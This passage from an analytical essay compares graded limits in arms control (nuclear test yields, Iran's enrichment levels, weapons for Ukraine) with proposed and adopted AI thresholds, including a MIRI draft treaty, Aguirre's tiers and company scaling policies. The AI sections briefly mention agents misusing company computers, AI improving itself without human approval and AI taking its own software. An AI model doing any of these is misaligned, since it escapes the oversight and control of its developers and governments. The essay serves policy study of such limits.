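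Slicing can fail. Schelling thought that the Soviet Union had used the tactic in Cuba for a long time without realising that the United States would tolerate only so much. He also suggested that a defender who can't define every violation should sometimes react when it doesn't have to, like a landowner who sets an occasional booby trap at random. An attacker that can't tell which slice will provoke a response has to treat each one as risky. But unpredictable responses would fit badly into an AI agreement, which is meant to let each side know what to expect at each threshold. A government that retaliated at random would also struggle to persuade its rival that it was still keeping the agreement.

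### When one crossing weakens the next line

A defender that gives up one line may find the others harder to hold. Schelling imagined the United States letting the Soviet Union have California, and he saw no way to persuade Soviet leaders afterwards that the Americans would fight at the Mississippi. If the Americans then attacked when the Soviets reached for Texas, he joked, the Soviets "could sue for breach of promise", since they had every reason to think Texas was available too. Giving up one line can make the next one more dangerous as well as weaker, because the side that crosses the next one may not expect resistance.

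Schelling also thought that some commitments weaken once they have degrees. The Soviet bloc had once been a single territory within one border, and the West treated an attack on any part of it as an attack on the whole. Distant allies such as Cuba made membership a matter of degree. If Moscow hedged its promises to them, he argued, others would question its promises everywhere. By the same logic, mild responses at the lower thresholds of an AI agreement could lead rivals to expect mild responses at the higher ones.

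Adding rungs can weaken each one, and how much this matters depends on how far one failure damages the next line. For example, a single line might hold with a probability of 0.8, while four weaker lines each hold with a probability of 0.5. If the four are independent, the probability that they all fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.06. At least one therefore holds with a probability of about 0.94, which makes the ladder better than the single line at keeping the rivals from the top.

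Now suppose each failure halves the next line's chance of holding. The chances are then 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, and the chance that at least one line holds falls to 0.69, so the single line is better. The two arrangements are equally good when each failure reduces the next line's chance to about 70% of the previous line's.

These figures measure only whether the rivals reach the top, but the harm done on the way matters too. If reaching the top causes a loss of 10 per period, the average losses are as follows.

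| Arrangement | Chance that some line holds | Average loss if each step does equal harm | Average loss if only the last step does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line at 0.8 | 0.80 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Four independent lines at 0.5 | 0.94 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| Four lines, each failure halving the next chance | 0.69 | 3.8 | 3.1 |

If the harm builds up evenly, even independent lines do slightly worse than the single line, because the rivals cross the first of them half the time. The case for a ladder is much stronger if most of the danger lies at the top.

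It is also generous to assume that the lines fail independently. Even if each line stays as credible as before, one cause can break them all. Suppose there is an even chance that a rival is determined to win the race whatever the consequences, and that otherwise it will respect any line. The chance that a single line holds is then 0.5, and the chance that at least one of four lines holds is also 0.5, because a rival that ignores the first will ignore the rest. Extra lines still help against a rival that is wavering or has misjudged the situation.

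The historical evidence is mixed on whether one failure to uphold a commitment weakens others. Schelling cites the Volciani, a people in ancient Spain. Rome asked them for an alliance shortly after failing to defend its ally Saguntum against Hannibal, and they told the Romans to look for friends where nobody had heard of Saguntum. Yet the United States let East Germany build the Berlin Wall in 1961 and kept its garrison in West Berlin. Schelling thought the wall had done the United States some harm, but the distinction between East and West Berlin gave American diplomats a way to limit the damage, since they could argue that the wall did not violate any essential Western right. Kahn's prediction about repeated nuclear use suggests that the damage may grow with each failure.

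### Ending the whole agreement after one crossing

One remedy for all three problems is to treat any crossing as the end of the entire agreement. In the five-line example, a state that crossed the first line would then lose 10 per period from the next period on, instead of 2. The first line would deter gains up to 90, as a single line does, so a gain of 20 would tempt nobody. Crossing one line would also carry the same penalty as crossing all five, and nobody would have to wonder how one failure affected the next line.

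The threat of an unrestrained race is hard to believe. Suppose one state crosses the first line anyway. Its rival has already suffered that loss and can't recover it by escalating. If both go straight to the top, each loses a further 8 per period, worth 72 in all. If they stop at the second line, which can hold without any special threat, they lose nothing more. The injured state would have to give up 72 to punish a crossing that caused it a loss of 18. A cheater that works this out will expect a diplomatic response rather than an unrestrained race.

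Schelling considered a nuclear version of the same threat. If the United States could make the Soviet Union believe it would start a general war over every minor infraction, it could set any rules it liked. But Soviet leaders would expect the Americans to reconsider and find a way to give them what Schelling's children called "one more chance".

The threat isn't entirely empty, because if each state expects the other to race after a crossing, each may race to avoid falling behind and so bring about the collapse both fear. But two governments that can still talk would each gain by agreeing to stop at the second line instead. Game theorists call an agreement renegotiation-proof if the parties would carry out its punishments despite this temptation, and they usually wouldn't carry out one that hurts both sides this badly.

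Schelling argued that a state could make a doubted threat believable by giving up the option of backing down. The Chinese Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek put many of his best troops on Quemoy, a small island close to the Communist mainland, where evacuation under fire would have been extremely difficult. If the Communists attacked, the troops would have to fight, and the United States would probably have to help them. It is harder to give up the option of backing down in an AI agreement. A treaty could expire automatically after any violation, but this would only permit the two states to race, not force them to, and they could sign a replacement the next day.

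Even if rivals believed a total threat, it would create another danger. Suppose that inspectors have a 2% chance each year of wrongly reporting a crossing at each of five thresholds. If a single report ends the agreement, the chance that a false alarm ends it is almost 10% in the first year and about 64% over ten years. Adding thresholds raises that chance. The states would then have good reason to ignore doubtful reports, as a rival using salami tactics would want.

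The five-line example needs much less than a total threat. Each line deters a gain of 18, but crossing is worth 20. An extra penalty of 2 for the cheater, such as a brief trade restriction, would make every line hold, including the first. Rivals could believe in this penalty more easily because the injured state could impose it without ruining itself.

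## Graded limits on nuclear tests, uranium enrichment and arms for Ukraine

In a model, both sides can see the limits from the start, but governments that want graded limits have to choose a number, check that the other side keeps to it and decide how to respond to a breach. The United States and the Soviet Union did this for nuclear tests. Iran and six other countries did it for uranium enrichment but agreed on only one level. Western governments arming Ukraine had to guess where Russia's limits were.

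### A round number for nuclear explosions

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but they could still test underground. Violations were easy to notice, because an explosion in the open air scatters fallout that other countries can detect. The limit was also easy to keep. Both superpowers moved their tests underground, and most of their nuclear tests took place after 1963.

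The next limit between the United States and the Soviet Union, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, barred both from testing a weapon underground with a yield above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. As van der Vink and Paine (1993) recount in *The Politics of Verification*, the head of the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviet side replied, his secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, learned overnight that the defense secretary insisted on at least 150, and raised the figure.

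Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of the three limits. Van der Vink and Paine think Washington probably chose 150 kilotons because it hardly affected the American weapons programme and removed a possible Soviet advantage. The Soviet Union had apparently tested bombs of about 3,000 kilotons at a remote Arctic site, while large explosions in Nevada damaged buildings in Las Vegas. In *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76*, the former Soviet diplomat Timerbaev (2007) adds that missiles carrying several warheads had already reduced the need for very large tests. Both governments also wanted an agreement to strengthen détente.

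The limit took effect only in April 1976. Before then, the United States tested new warheads at roughly two to seven times the future limit and assumed the Soviet Union was doing something similar. The delay encouraged a rush of large tests, but it made the limit easier to comply with afterwards, because each side believed the other already had the data it needed.

Neither country ratified the treaty until 1990, but according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), each had announced in 1976 that it would observe the limit. Over the next 14 years the United States carried out about 220 underground explosions and the Soviet Union about 278. On the best estimates, a few Soviet tests appeared to exceed 150 kilotons, but random measurement error would explain that many.

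The two sides also agreed in advance to tolerate one or two slight, unintentional breaches of the yield limit a year, because weapon designers can't predict a yield exactly. Officials called this the "whoops" clause. A companion treaty in 1976 applied the same limit to single explosions for purposes such as digging canals, so that neither side could disguise a large weapon test as engineering.

The limit survived the breakdown of détente at the end of the 1970s, so goodwill can't be the main explanation. More likely, neither side had much to gain by exceeding it. Missiles were becoming more accurate, which made very large warheads less useful, and designers were getting better at predicting high yields from smaller tests. An arbitrary number can evidently work as a threshold between hostile states, at least when they have written it down and don't strongly want to exceed it.

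### What disputed measurements did

Seismologists estimate the yield of an underground explosion by measuring its ground waves at many stations and calculating an average magnitude, *M*. They then find the yield in kilotons, *q*, from a formula of the form *M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + bias correction. They calculate *A* and *B* from past explosions of known yield, and the bias correction allows for differences in the rock.

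American analysts had calibrated the formula mainly on tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the seismic wave. The rock under the Soviet sites absorbs less, so the same explosion looks bigger there. The analysts knew about the problem from an 80-kiloton test in Alaska in 1965, for which the formula gave 300 kilotons.

As soon as the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel accepted that the estimates needed correcting, but recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. As a result, legal tests near the limit could look like violations. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused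 the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the violations as established.

American officials said their estimates of test yields were accurate to within a factor of two. That means 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Half would be above 150, so a state that tested at the limit would appear to break it about half the time.

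Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had only one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or less, and the same chance of measuring 600 or more. If the errors were independent, two such tests would both measure 150 or less only once in 1,600 attempts. These odds account only for random error. A wrong bias correction would shift every measurement in the same direction.

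Better measurements were possible. If three independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of 2, combining them reduces the factor to 2^(1/√3), or about 1.5. The superpowers could have removed most of the bias by exchanging the true yields of a few past tests. The treaty provided for such an exchange, but only after ratification, and senators who doubted the measurements were reluctant to ratify. The exchange took place in 1988.

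That year the two governments also measured each other's nuclear tests. The Reagan administration favoured CORRTEX, which estimates a bomb's yield from how fast the shock wave crushes an electrical cable near it. At the Nevada test, CORRTEX gave a yield of about 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent American violation of the treaty. Soviet seismic instruments, which the Americans had dismissed as unreliable, gave 140 kilotons. The State Department announced that the test had complied with the treaty.

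The disputes did not lead either side to abandon the limit, but they took up much of a decade. Van der Vink and Paine argue that American opponents of a complete ban deliberately exaggerated the uncertainty. CORRTEX could not detect secret tests because its cable has to be laid beforehand. According to a former Pentagon official, some in the government saw this as an advantage because time spent on CORRTEX would delay a full ban.

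### Whether one step led to the next

According to PNND, a network of parliamentarians who favour disarmament, the 1974 treaty committed both countries to continue negotiating towards an end to all underground weapon tests. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, in its *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017), credits the treaty with helping to prepare for the complete ban of 1996.

American politicians disagreed about where the 1974 treaty limiting nuclear tests would lead. President Carter withdrew it from the Senate because he wanted a complete ban and thought an intermediate limit contributed little. His administration also feared that opponents would attach conditions to ratification that ruled out going further. Reagan and Bush opposed further limits and insisted on settling the 1974 treaty first, but some others who opposed further limits feared that ratifying it would gradually lead to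 a full ban.

In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined. The Reagan administration refused, and Soviet tests resumed in February 1987. Von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine (1987) argued in *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban* for another intermediate step, a much lower limit on yields, but the superpowers never adopted one.

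The final pressure to end testing came largely from other sources. Two Soviet tests leaked radioactive material in February 1989, and a protest movement in Kazakhstan demanded the closure of the test site there. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990 and announced a moratorium a year later. France joined in April 1992. That September the US Congress halted American tests for nine months, allowed no more than 15 after that, and required an end to testing after 1996 unless another country continued testing.

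The earlier dispute led to better monitoring of nuclear tests. In 1986 a private American group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences installed seismic stations around the test site in Kazakhstan, and a larger network followed. In 1993 van der Vink and Paine wrote that monitoring was no longer a serious obstacle to a complete ban. The 150-kiloton limit therefore helped indirectly by making governments learn to check each other, but for years it also gave opponents of a ban something else to negotiate about.

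The 1996 treaty bans every nuclear explosion, which removes disputes over whether a test exceeded the earlier 150-kiloton limit. It is still not in force. The encyclopedia article *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* lists nine states that must still ratify it, including the United States, whose Senate rejected it in 1999. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. The American and Russian pauses in testing nevertheless lasted more than three decades. Both countries had also observed the 150-kiloton limit before it became binding.

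### Iran's climb from 3.67% to 60%

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction most easily. Centrifuges raise that share. Most power reactors need 3 to 5%, and weapons designers prefer about 90%. In a 2015 agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, Iran accepted a cap of 3.67% for 15 years and a low limit on its stockpile. In return, the other parties lifted many of their sanctions. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, checked that Iran was complying.

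The percentages understate the importance of the early rungs. Natural uranium contains about 140 other atoms for every atom of uranium-235. At 3.67% enrichment there are 26, at 20% four, and at 60% fewer than one. Most of the separation work therefore comes at the early rungs. The third column of the table uses the standard formula for this work and assumes that the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235.

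| Level | When Iran reached it | Share of the work needed for 90% | What came just before | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | Cap agreed in 2015 | 59% | Two years of talks | Relief from sanctions in January 2016 |
| 4.5% | July 2019 | 65% | US withdrawal in 2018 and renewed sanctions | European protests, then a formal dispute procedure in January 2020 |
| 20% | January 2021 | 89% | The killing of a leading Iranian nuclear scientist | European protests, then indirect talks with the new US administration |
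| 60% | April 2021 | 97% | Sabotage at the Natanz enrichment plant | More protests, while the talks continued |

Iran stayed under the cap for more than a year after President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018. It then exceeded it in steps, and said it would go back under it if it got relief from sanctions. Enriching uranium to 4.5% had little military value. The step to 20% was more serious, partly because the IAEA (2025) classes uranium at or above that level as highly enriched.

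The parties had agreed on no fallback limit above 3.67% enrichment and no specific penalty for passing 4.5%, 20% or 60%. Iran chose the three higher levels itself to put pressure on the other side. Washington had already reimposed its heaviest sanctions before Iran's first step, so it had few moderate penalties left to threaten. Each step brought Iran much closer to a bomb than the response suggested.

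Iran also made its position on the ladder harder to see. In February 2021, between the steps to 20% and 60%, it stopped applying an agreement that gave inspectors wider access and stopped giving early notice of new nuclear facilities. Inspectors lost access to the workshops that made centrifuges. According to the conflict research organisation Crisis Group, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi later warned that the agency was becoming less confident that it could maintain "continuity of knowledge" about the programme. The stockpile was still growing in June 2024, as UN News reported in *Iran's uranium stockpile grows following three years of denied access* (2024).

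Iran never announced enrichment to 90%. Going from 60% to 90% takes only about 3% of the total enrichment work, and a bomb can be made from less enriched material. But governments had long described 90% as weapons grade, and Iran had no convincing civilian reason to make it, so producing it would have looked like a decision to build a bomb. When inspectors found particles enriched to 83.7% in early 2023, Iran explained them as unintended fluctuations. Its leaders apparently understood that other governments would treat enrichment above 60% differently.

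The 90% threshold had the clarity that Schelling valued, but it came too late, because Iran could do almost all the enrichment work without reaching it.

### The strikes and the loss of inspection

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. Iran had been enriching uranium to 60% for four years, and it was attacked even though it had not moved to 90%, the best-known threshold.

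Before the attacks, Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60% material. In *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the Associated Press reports Grossi's estimate that the 60% material could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them.

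The strikes destroyed one of three working enrichment plants and at least badly damaged the other two, according to Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025). Iranian officials said the damage had stopped enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, but the uranium enriched to 60% probably survived. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. A year after the strikes, the agency could provide no information on the stockpile's size, composition or whereabouts.

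Attempts to restore inspections failed repeatedly. Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures in Cairo in September 2025. Later that month six UN resolutions requiring Iran to suspend enrichment came back into force. In November the agency's board demanded more information, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) dates the ceasefire to 8 April and a memorandum on ending the war to 18 June. The Associated Press reported in *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) that the draft required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium and offered a sanctions waiver in return. The United States and Iran gave themselves until 17 August to agree on the details and missed the deadline.

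In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Britain, France, Germany and the United States argued for the vote on the grounds that a state can't suspend its inspection duties under any circumstances, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). Iran answers that inspections can't resume while Washington threatens to bomb the sites inspectors would visit.

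By November 2026 Iran had not let inspectors into any of the nuclear sites damaged in the June 2025 strikes. The inspectors still didn't know the exact location of a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran had declared just before the attacks. Satellite images showed vehicles moving around tunnels there that are thought to hold much of Iran's most enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) records that Trump then said he did not need a deal. In early December Iran's foreign minister said his country was ready to talk if Washington was sincere.

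Iran kept to the 3.67% cap while it received something in return, and for about a year afterward. The later levels restrained Iran much less, although inspectors could measure them precisely. Bombing the plants set back enrichment, but it also deprived outsiders of most of their knowledge of how close Iran was to a weapon. Sabotaging a rival's AI project could have the same drawback if the rival responded by expelling inspectors and moving its work somewhere secret.

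### Heavier weapons for Ukraine

Russia and the West never agreed on which weapons Ukraine could receive, but President Biden set limits for his own government, described in *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (Stein, 2023). The United States would not seek a war between NATO and Russia, fight Russian forces unless they attacked it or its allies, try to remove Vladimir Putin from power, or help Ukraine strike beyond its borders. Biden also warned Russia of severe consequences if it used nuclear weapons.

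Within those limits, Western governments sent a heavier or longer-range weapon, waited to see how Russia reacted, and then considered the next one. Stein follows this sequence until June 2023, and the last row of the table adds the most important later step.

| Date | Weapon or permission | Russian warning | What followed outside the battlefield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | Javelin anti-tank and Stinger anti-aircraft missiles | Putin threatened outsiders who interfered with unprecedented consequences | No attack on NATO |
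| Mid-2022 | HIMARS rocket launchers, with rockets too short-ranged to reach Russia | Putin threatened to hit new targets if Ukraine got longer-range missiles | No attack on NATO |
| January 2023 | Challenger, Leopard 2 and Abrams tanks | The speaker of Russia's parliament warned of a global catastrophe | No attack on NATO |
| May 2023 | British Storm Shadow missiles able to reach Crimea, and training on F-16 fighters | Russian leaders had threatened "judgment day" over an attack on Crimea | No attack on NATO |
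| November 2024 | US permission to fire ATACMS missiles into Russia | Putin had said this would put NATO countries at war with Russia | Russia loosened its nuclear doctrine and fired a new intermediate-range missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro |

Russia took some physical steps before November 2024. In 2023 it moved tactical nuclear weapons to Belarus, where they stayed under Russian control. But for more than two years it reacted to new Western weapons mostly with words.

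The most dangerous moment came as Ukrainian troops advanced, not after an arms delivery. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*, examines Voice of America's claim that Russia made 135 nuclear threats between February 2022 and December 2024. He considers most of them frightening allusions or symbolic gestures, made without any change in Russia's nuclear forces. The exception came in late September and early October 2022, when evidence suggested that Russian commanders were preparing for possible nuclear use to stop the Ukrainian advance.

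American officials responded with questions, reassurances and threats. General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, discussed Russia's rules for nuclear use with his counterpart, Valery Gerasimov, who described a narrow set of conditions that matched Russia's published doctrine. The CIA director warned Russia's foreign intelligence chief of serious consequences. Officials also signalled that the United States would answer a tactical nuclear strike with conventional force. On 27 October Putin said that Russia saw no need to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine.

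### Two readings of the same steps

On one reading, the West used salami tactics successfully. Each new weapon was a small addition to what Ukraine already had, and none seemed worth a war with NATO. Fighter jets were out of the question in February 2022, but by May 2023 Biden was promising that allies would supply them. He also loosened his own limits. American officials had said they would not enable strikes beyond Ukraine's borders, but later said they would not object if Ukraine used its own weapons for them.

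Many critics of Biden's caution argue that most of Russia's red lines never existed. They say Putin was bluffing, because using nuclear weapons would have lost him the support of China and India, and that slow arms deliveries gave Russia time it should not have had. Stein answers that nobody outside Putin's small circle knows his intentions well enough to be sure. She also points out that shortages and the need for training would have delayed many of the weapons anyway, and that Russia may have held back partly because the United States did.

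Stein herself thinks small steps let Washington learn where the danger lay. It could take a step, wait, and revise its estimate, a method she calls "learning by doing." On her account, Putin may not have known his own limits in advance, in which case no intelligence could have revealed them. The conversation between Milley and Gerasimov supports her view because it reduced uncertainty on both sides.

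But she also warns that leaders can infer too much from success. The former Russian diplomat Nikolai Sokov told her that with small steps, "most likely you will not know that you have crossed the red line". A calculation shows why. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the other side has no red line, and that if it has one, the line is equally likely to be at any of ten steps. The first step has a 5% chance of crossing it. After six safe steps, the chance that there is no line has risen to 71%, but the chance that the next step crosses one has also risen, to 7%, because any line must be at one of the four remaining steps.

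The danger can therefore grow even as people become more confident that the warnings are a bluff. The calculation treats the line as fixed, so the real risk may change faster than it shows. Stein warned that if Russian leaders feared a serious defeat, they might decide that words had failed and start moving weapons or raising alert levels. In November 2024 Russia did go beyond words, although it still did not attack NATO or use a nuclear weapon.

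Both readings can be true, but of different red lines. Western governments wore down Russia's objections to particular weapons, and they learned that Russia would tolerate tanks and fighters. The crisis of autumn 2022 suggests that Russian leaders cared more about losing on the battlefield than about which weapons caused the loss. A list of weapons was a poor guide to that danger, though the weapons helped cause it.

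### Agreement, measurement and response

The table compares the main lines in the three cases.

| Line | Did the rivals agree on it? | Could they tell when someone crossed it? | What backed it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No open-air tests (1963) | Yes | Easily | The other side could resume | Held between the superpowers |
| 150 kilotons (1974) | Yes | Only roughly near the limit | The other side could resume large tests | Held |
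| 3.67% enrichment (2015) | Yes | Precisely, with inspectors present | Relief from sanctions | Held until a year after the US withdrew the relief |
| 20% and 60% enrichment | No | Precisely at first | Protests and sanctions already in force | Iran crossed both |
| 90% enrichment | Tacitly | Precisely at first | A likely military attack | Iran stayed below it, and its enemies attacked anyway |
| Particular weapons for Ukraine | No | Deliveries were visible, but Russia's limits were not | Mostly words until November 2024 | The West crossed them repeatedly |
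| No direct combat between NATO and Russia | Tacitly | Fairly easily | The risk of nuclear war | Held through 2024 |

Agreement seems to have mattered more than precise measurement. The superpowers kept to a nuclear test limit that they could measure only to within a factor of two, while inspectors who could weigh Iran's uranium to a tenth of a kilogram could not stop it from accumulating. The tacit limits held best where both sides feared the consequences of crossing them. This is only a rough pattern, because the agreed limits were also the easiest to keep. Governments tend to sign limits they can live with, so that ease may explain why the limits held better than the agreement does.

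Studying famous disputes also tends to make graded limits look weaker than they are, because historians and journalists write more about limits that someone tested or broke than about those nobody challenged. Iran kept to its enrichment cap for more than three years, but its later steps beyond it attracted far more attention. During the first year of the war in Ukraine, Russia refrained from attacking supply convoys on NATO territory, and this restraint made few headlines because there was no attack to report.

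A limit that goes unchallenged may still be weak, however. Neither superpower had much use for a 500-kiloton test by the late 1980s, so the absence of one is weak evidence that the 150-kiloton limit would have held if such a test had promised a decisive advantage.

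## Graded limits proposed or adopted for AI

The 1974 test ban limited only the size of explosions. Limits on AI vary more. At some rungs a developer has to stop, at others it has to wait for a set time, and at most rungs it may continue once it meets a condition, such as better protection against theft. A condition that a company can easily meet will not delay it for long, so a ladder with many rungs may have few that keep a developer from continuing.

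### An early stop

The strictest of these proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to make it safe. Scher and colleagues think that could take decades.

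The draft sorts training runs by the number of operations they use. A developer could use up to 10²² operations without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, it would need approval, and inspectors would check that it used only approved methods. Anything larger would be illegal. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models released in 2025, took roughly 4 and 5 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would cover new models of a kind that many people already use, though they could keep using the existing ones.

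The draft would also ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside monitored buildings. If each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. The draft also restricts some research, because better methods let developers get more from the same computation. Members would respond to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions first. If those failed, they could disrupt the project, as states would under MAIM.

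Scher and colleagues set the threshold for their ban low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. A threshold that is too low would deprive people of some useful AI, but with one that is too high, they might not discover the mistake until they have a system they can't control. A series of higher limits would let governments learn as they went, as Stein thinks Washington did when it armed Ukraine, but this works only if they can survive the first serious mistake.

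They also argue that stopping gets harder once a dangerous model exists. Until then, inspectors can concentrate on training, which takes thousands of specialised chips. Afterwards they must also control who runs the finished model, which would require much more intrusive checks. If the model can do AI research, it may find ways to train others like it on fewer chips. Meanwhile, chips spread, and governments have more time to build secret facilities. A fallback limit higher up the ladder would therefore be harder to enforce than the first one.

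The draft is also gradual in that governments would begin with transparency and confidence-building, then add stricter rules as political support grew. These stages are steps in restraint, much like Schelling's instalments, and a new level of AI capability would not automatically trigger the next stage. The weakness is that AI would keep advancing during the early stages. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that their plan would probably work if governments adopted it soon, but that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to do so.

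### Conditions that rise with the danger

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025), a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, also proposes a ban at the top, with several tiers of conditions below it. He judges AI systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. A chess program, for example, is highly intelligent but can do only one thing. He thinks the great danger comes from systems that are strong in all three respects, because those could replace people altogether.

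| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on the risk and the use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Register with the government | Show that the risk is low, and pass an independent audit |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Get a safety plan approved | Meet stricter standards, including an off switch that nobody can remove |
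| 4 | Trained with more than 10²⁷ operations, or running at more than 10²⁰ a second | Banned | Banned |

The tier 4 ban would last until countries agreed to raise the cap. Developers of systems strong in all three respects would also face strict liability, so a victim would not have to prove that the developer had been careless. Aguirre wants national governments to start at once and build international agreements later.

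Basing the tiers on how many properties a system is "strong" in gives them some of the difference in kind that Schelling looked for. A system that handles only one task differs visibly from one that handles most tasks. But someone still has to decide when a system is "strong" in a property, and a developer that wants to stay in a lower tier has a reason to dispute that decision.

In 2024 a group of international scientists proposed a red line that no AI should improve itself or other AI without explicit human approval and help. They did not specify what counted as approval. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) tried to be more exact in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. The paper draws on a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and its co-authors work at both Chinese and Western institutions.

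The first of their two thresholds is the automation of most research inside an AI company. A company has reached it when giving up its AI agents would hurt productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. By then, its staff should thoroughly understand how they train and test their models and be able to detect agents that misuse the company's computers.

The second threshold is reached when AI agents could, within about a year, give themselves or other systems catastrophic capabilities, such as the ability to design weapons that kill tens of millions of people. They would have to be able to do this with less than 100 times the computation of a leading training run and help from no more than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. By then, companies should be telling their governments promptly about new dangers and have security good enough to stop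 well-funded thieves, or the AI itself, from taking the software.

Both thresholds are deadlines for preparation, but a company that reaches one unprepared faces no penalty. Clymer and colleagues call them "communication tools, not triggers for action". The thresholds could still give negotiators a shared definition to start from. Companies may never reach the second threshold, since it depends on whether software improvements alone can produce such rapid gains.

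### Laws that attach duties to a number

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can apply the same rules to models below it.

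California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations of training compute. Their main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, normally gives developers 15 days to report an incident. New York's law will give them 72 hours when it takes effect in January 2027.

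None of these laws requires a developer to stop training when it crosses the threshold. Even a developer that exceeds it tenfold complies if it carries out its duties. The Commission can, however, ask a company to restrict or withdraw a risky model from the European market, and can fine it for refusing.

These schemes also set different thresholds. The MIRI draft would ban training at a tenth of the level where the main European duties begin. The American duties begin at ten times the European level, and Aguirre's cap is ten times higher again. The differences aren't an error, because the schemes have different purposes. But none of the figures is an obvious focal point, since each is a power of ten and so are its neighbours.

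### What became of the companies' levels

Companies began setting graduated limits for themselves before these laws took effect, and their record is the closest evidence on whether such limits hold for AI. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, according to Anthropic (2026).

Anthropic's first policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). As models became more dangerous, the company would move from ASL-2 to ASL-3 and beyond. The policy described the first levels in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it tied each capability level to the safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. If the safeguards for any rung were not ready, the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful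 models", according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

The table lists the main changes at the three companies in 2025 and 2026.

| Date | Company | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Split its threshold for AI research into two levels, and added one for helping states develop weapons |
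| April 2025 | OpenAI | Dropped its two lowest levels and its persuasion category, and kept the levels High and Critical |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Put ASL-3 safeguards into effect |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | Treated ChatGPT agent as High for biological and chemical risk |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind | Found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off an early warning for cyberattacks without reaching the level itself, and later added a level for harmful manipulation |
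| February 2026 | OpenAI | Treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped the pause pledge and the fixed lists of safeguards for future levels |
| April to July 2026 | Anthropic | Revised its threshold for automated research twice and its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons once |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Announced that it had met its threshold for automated research |

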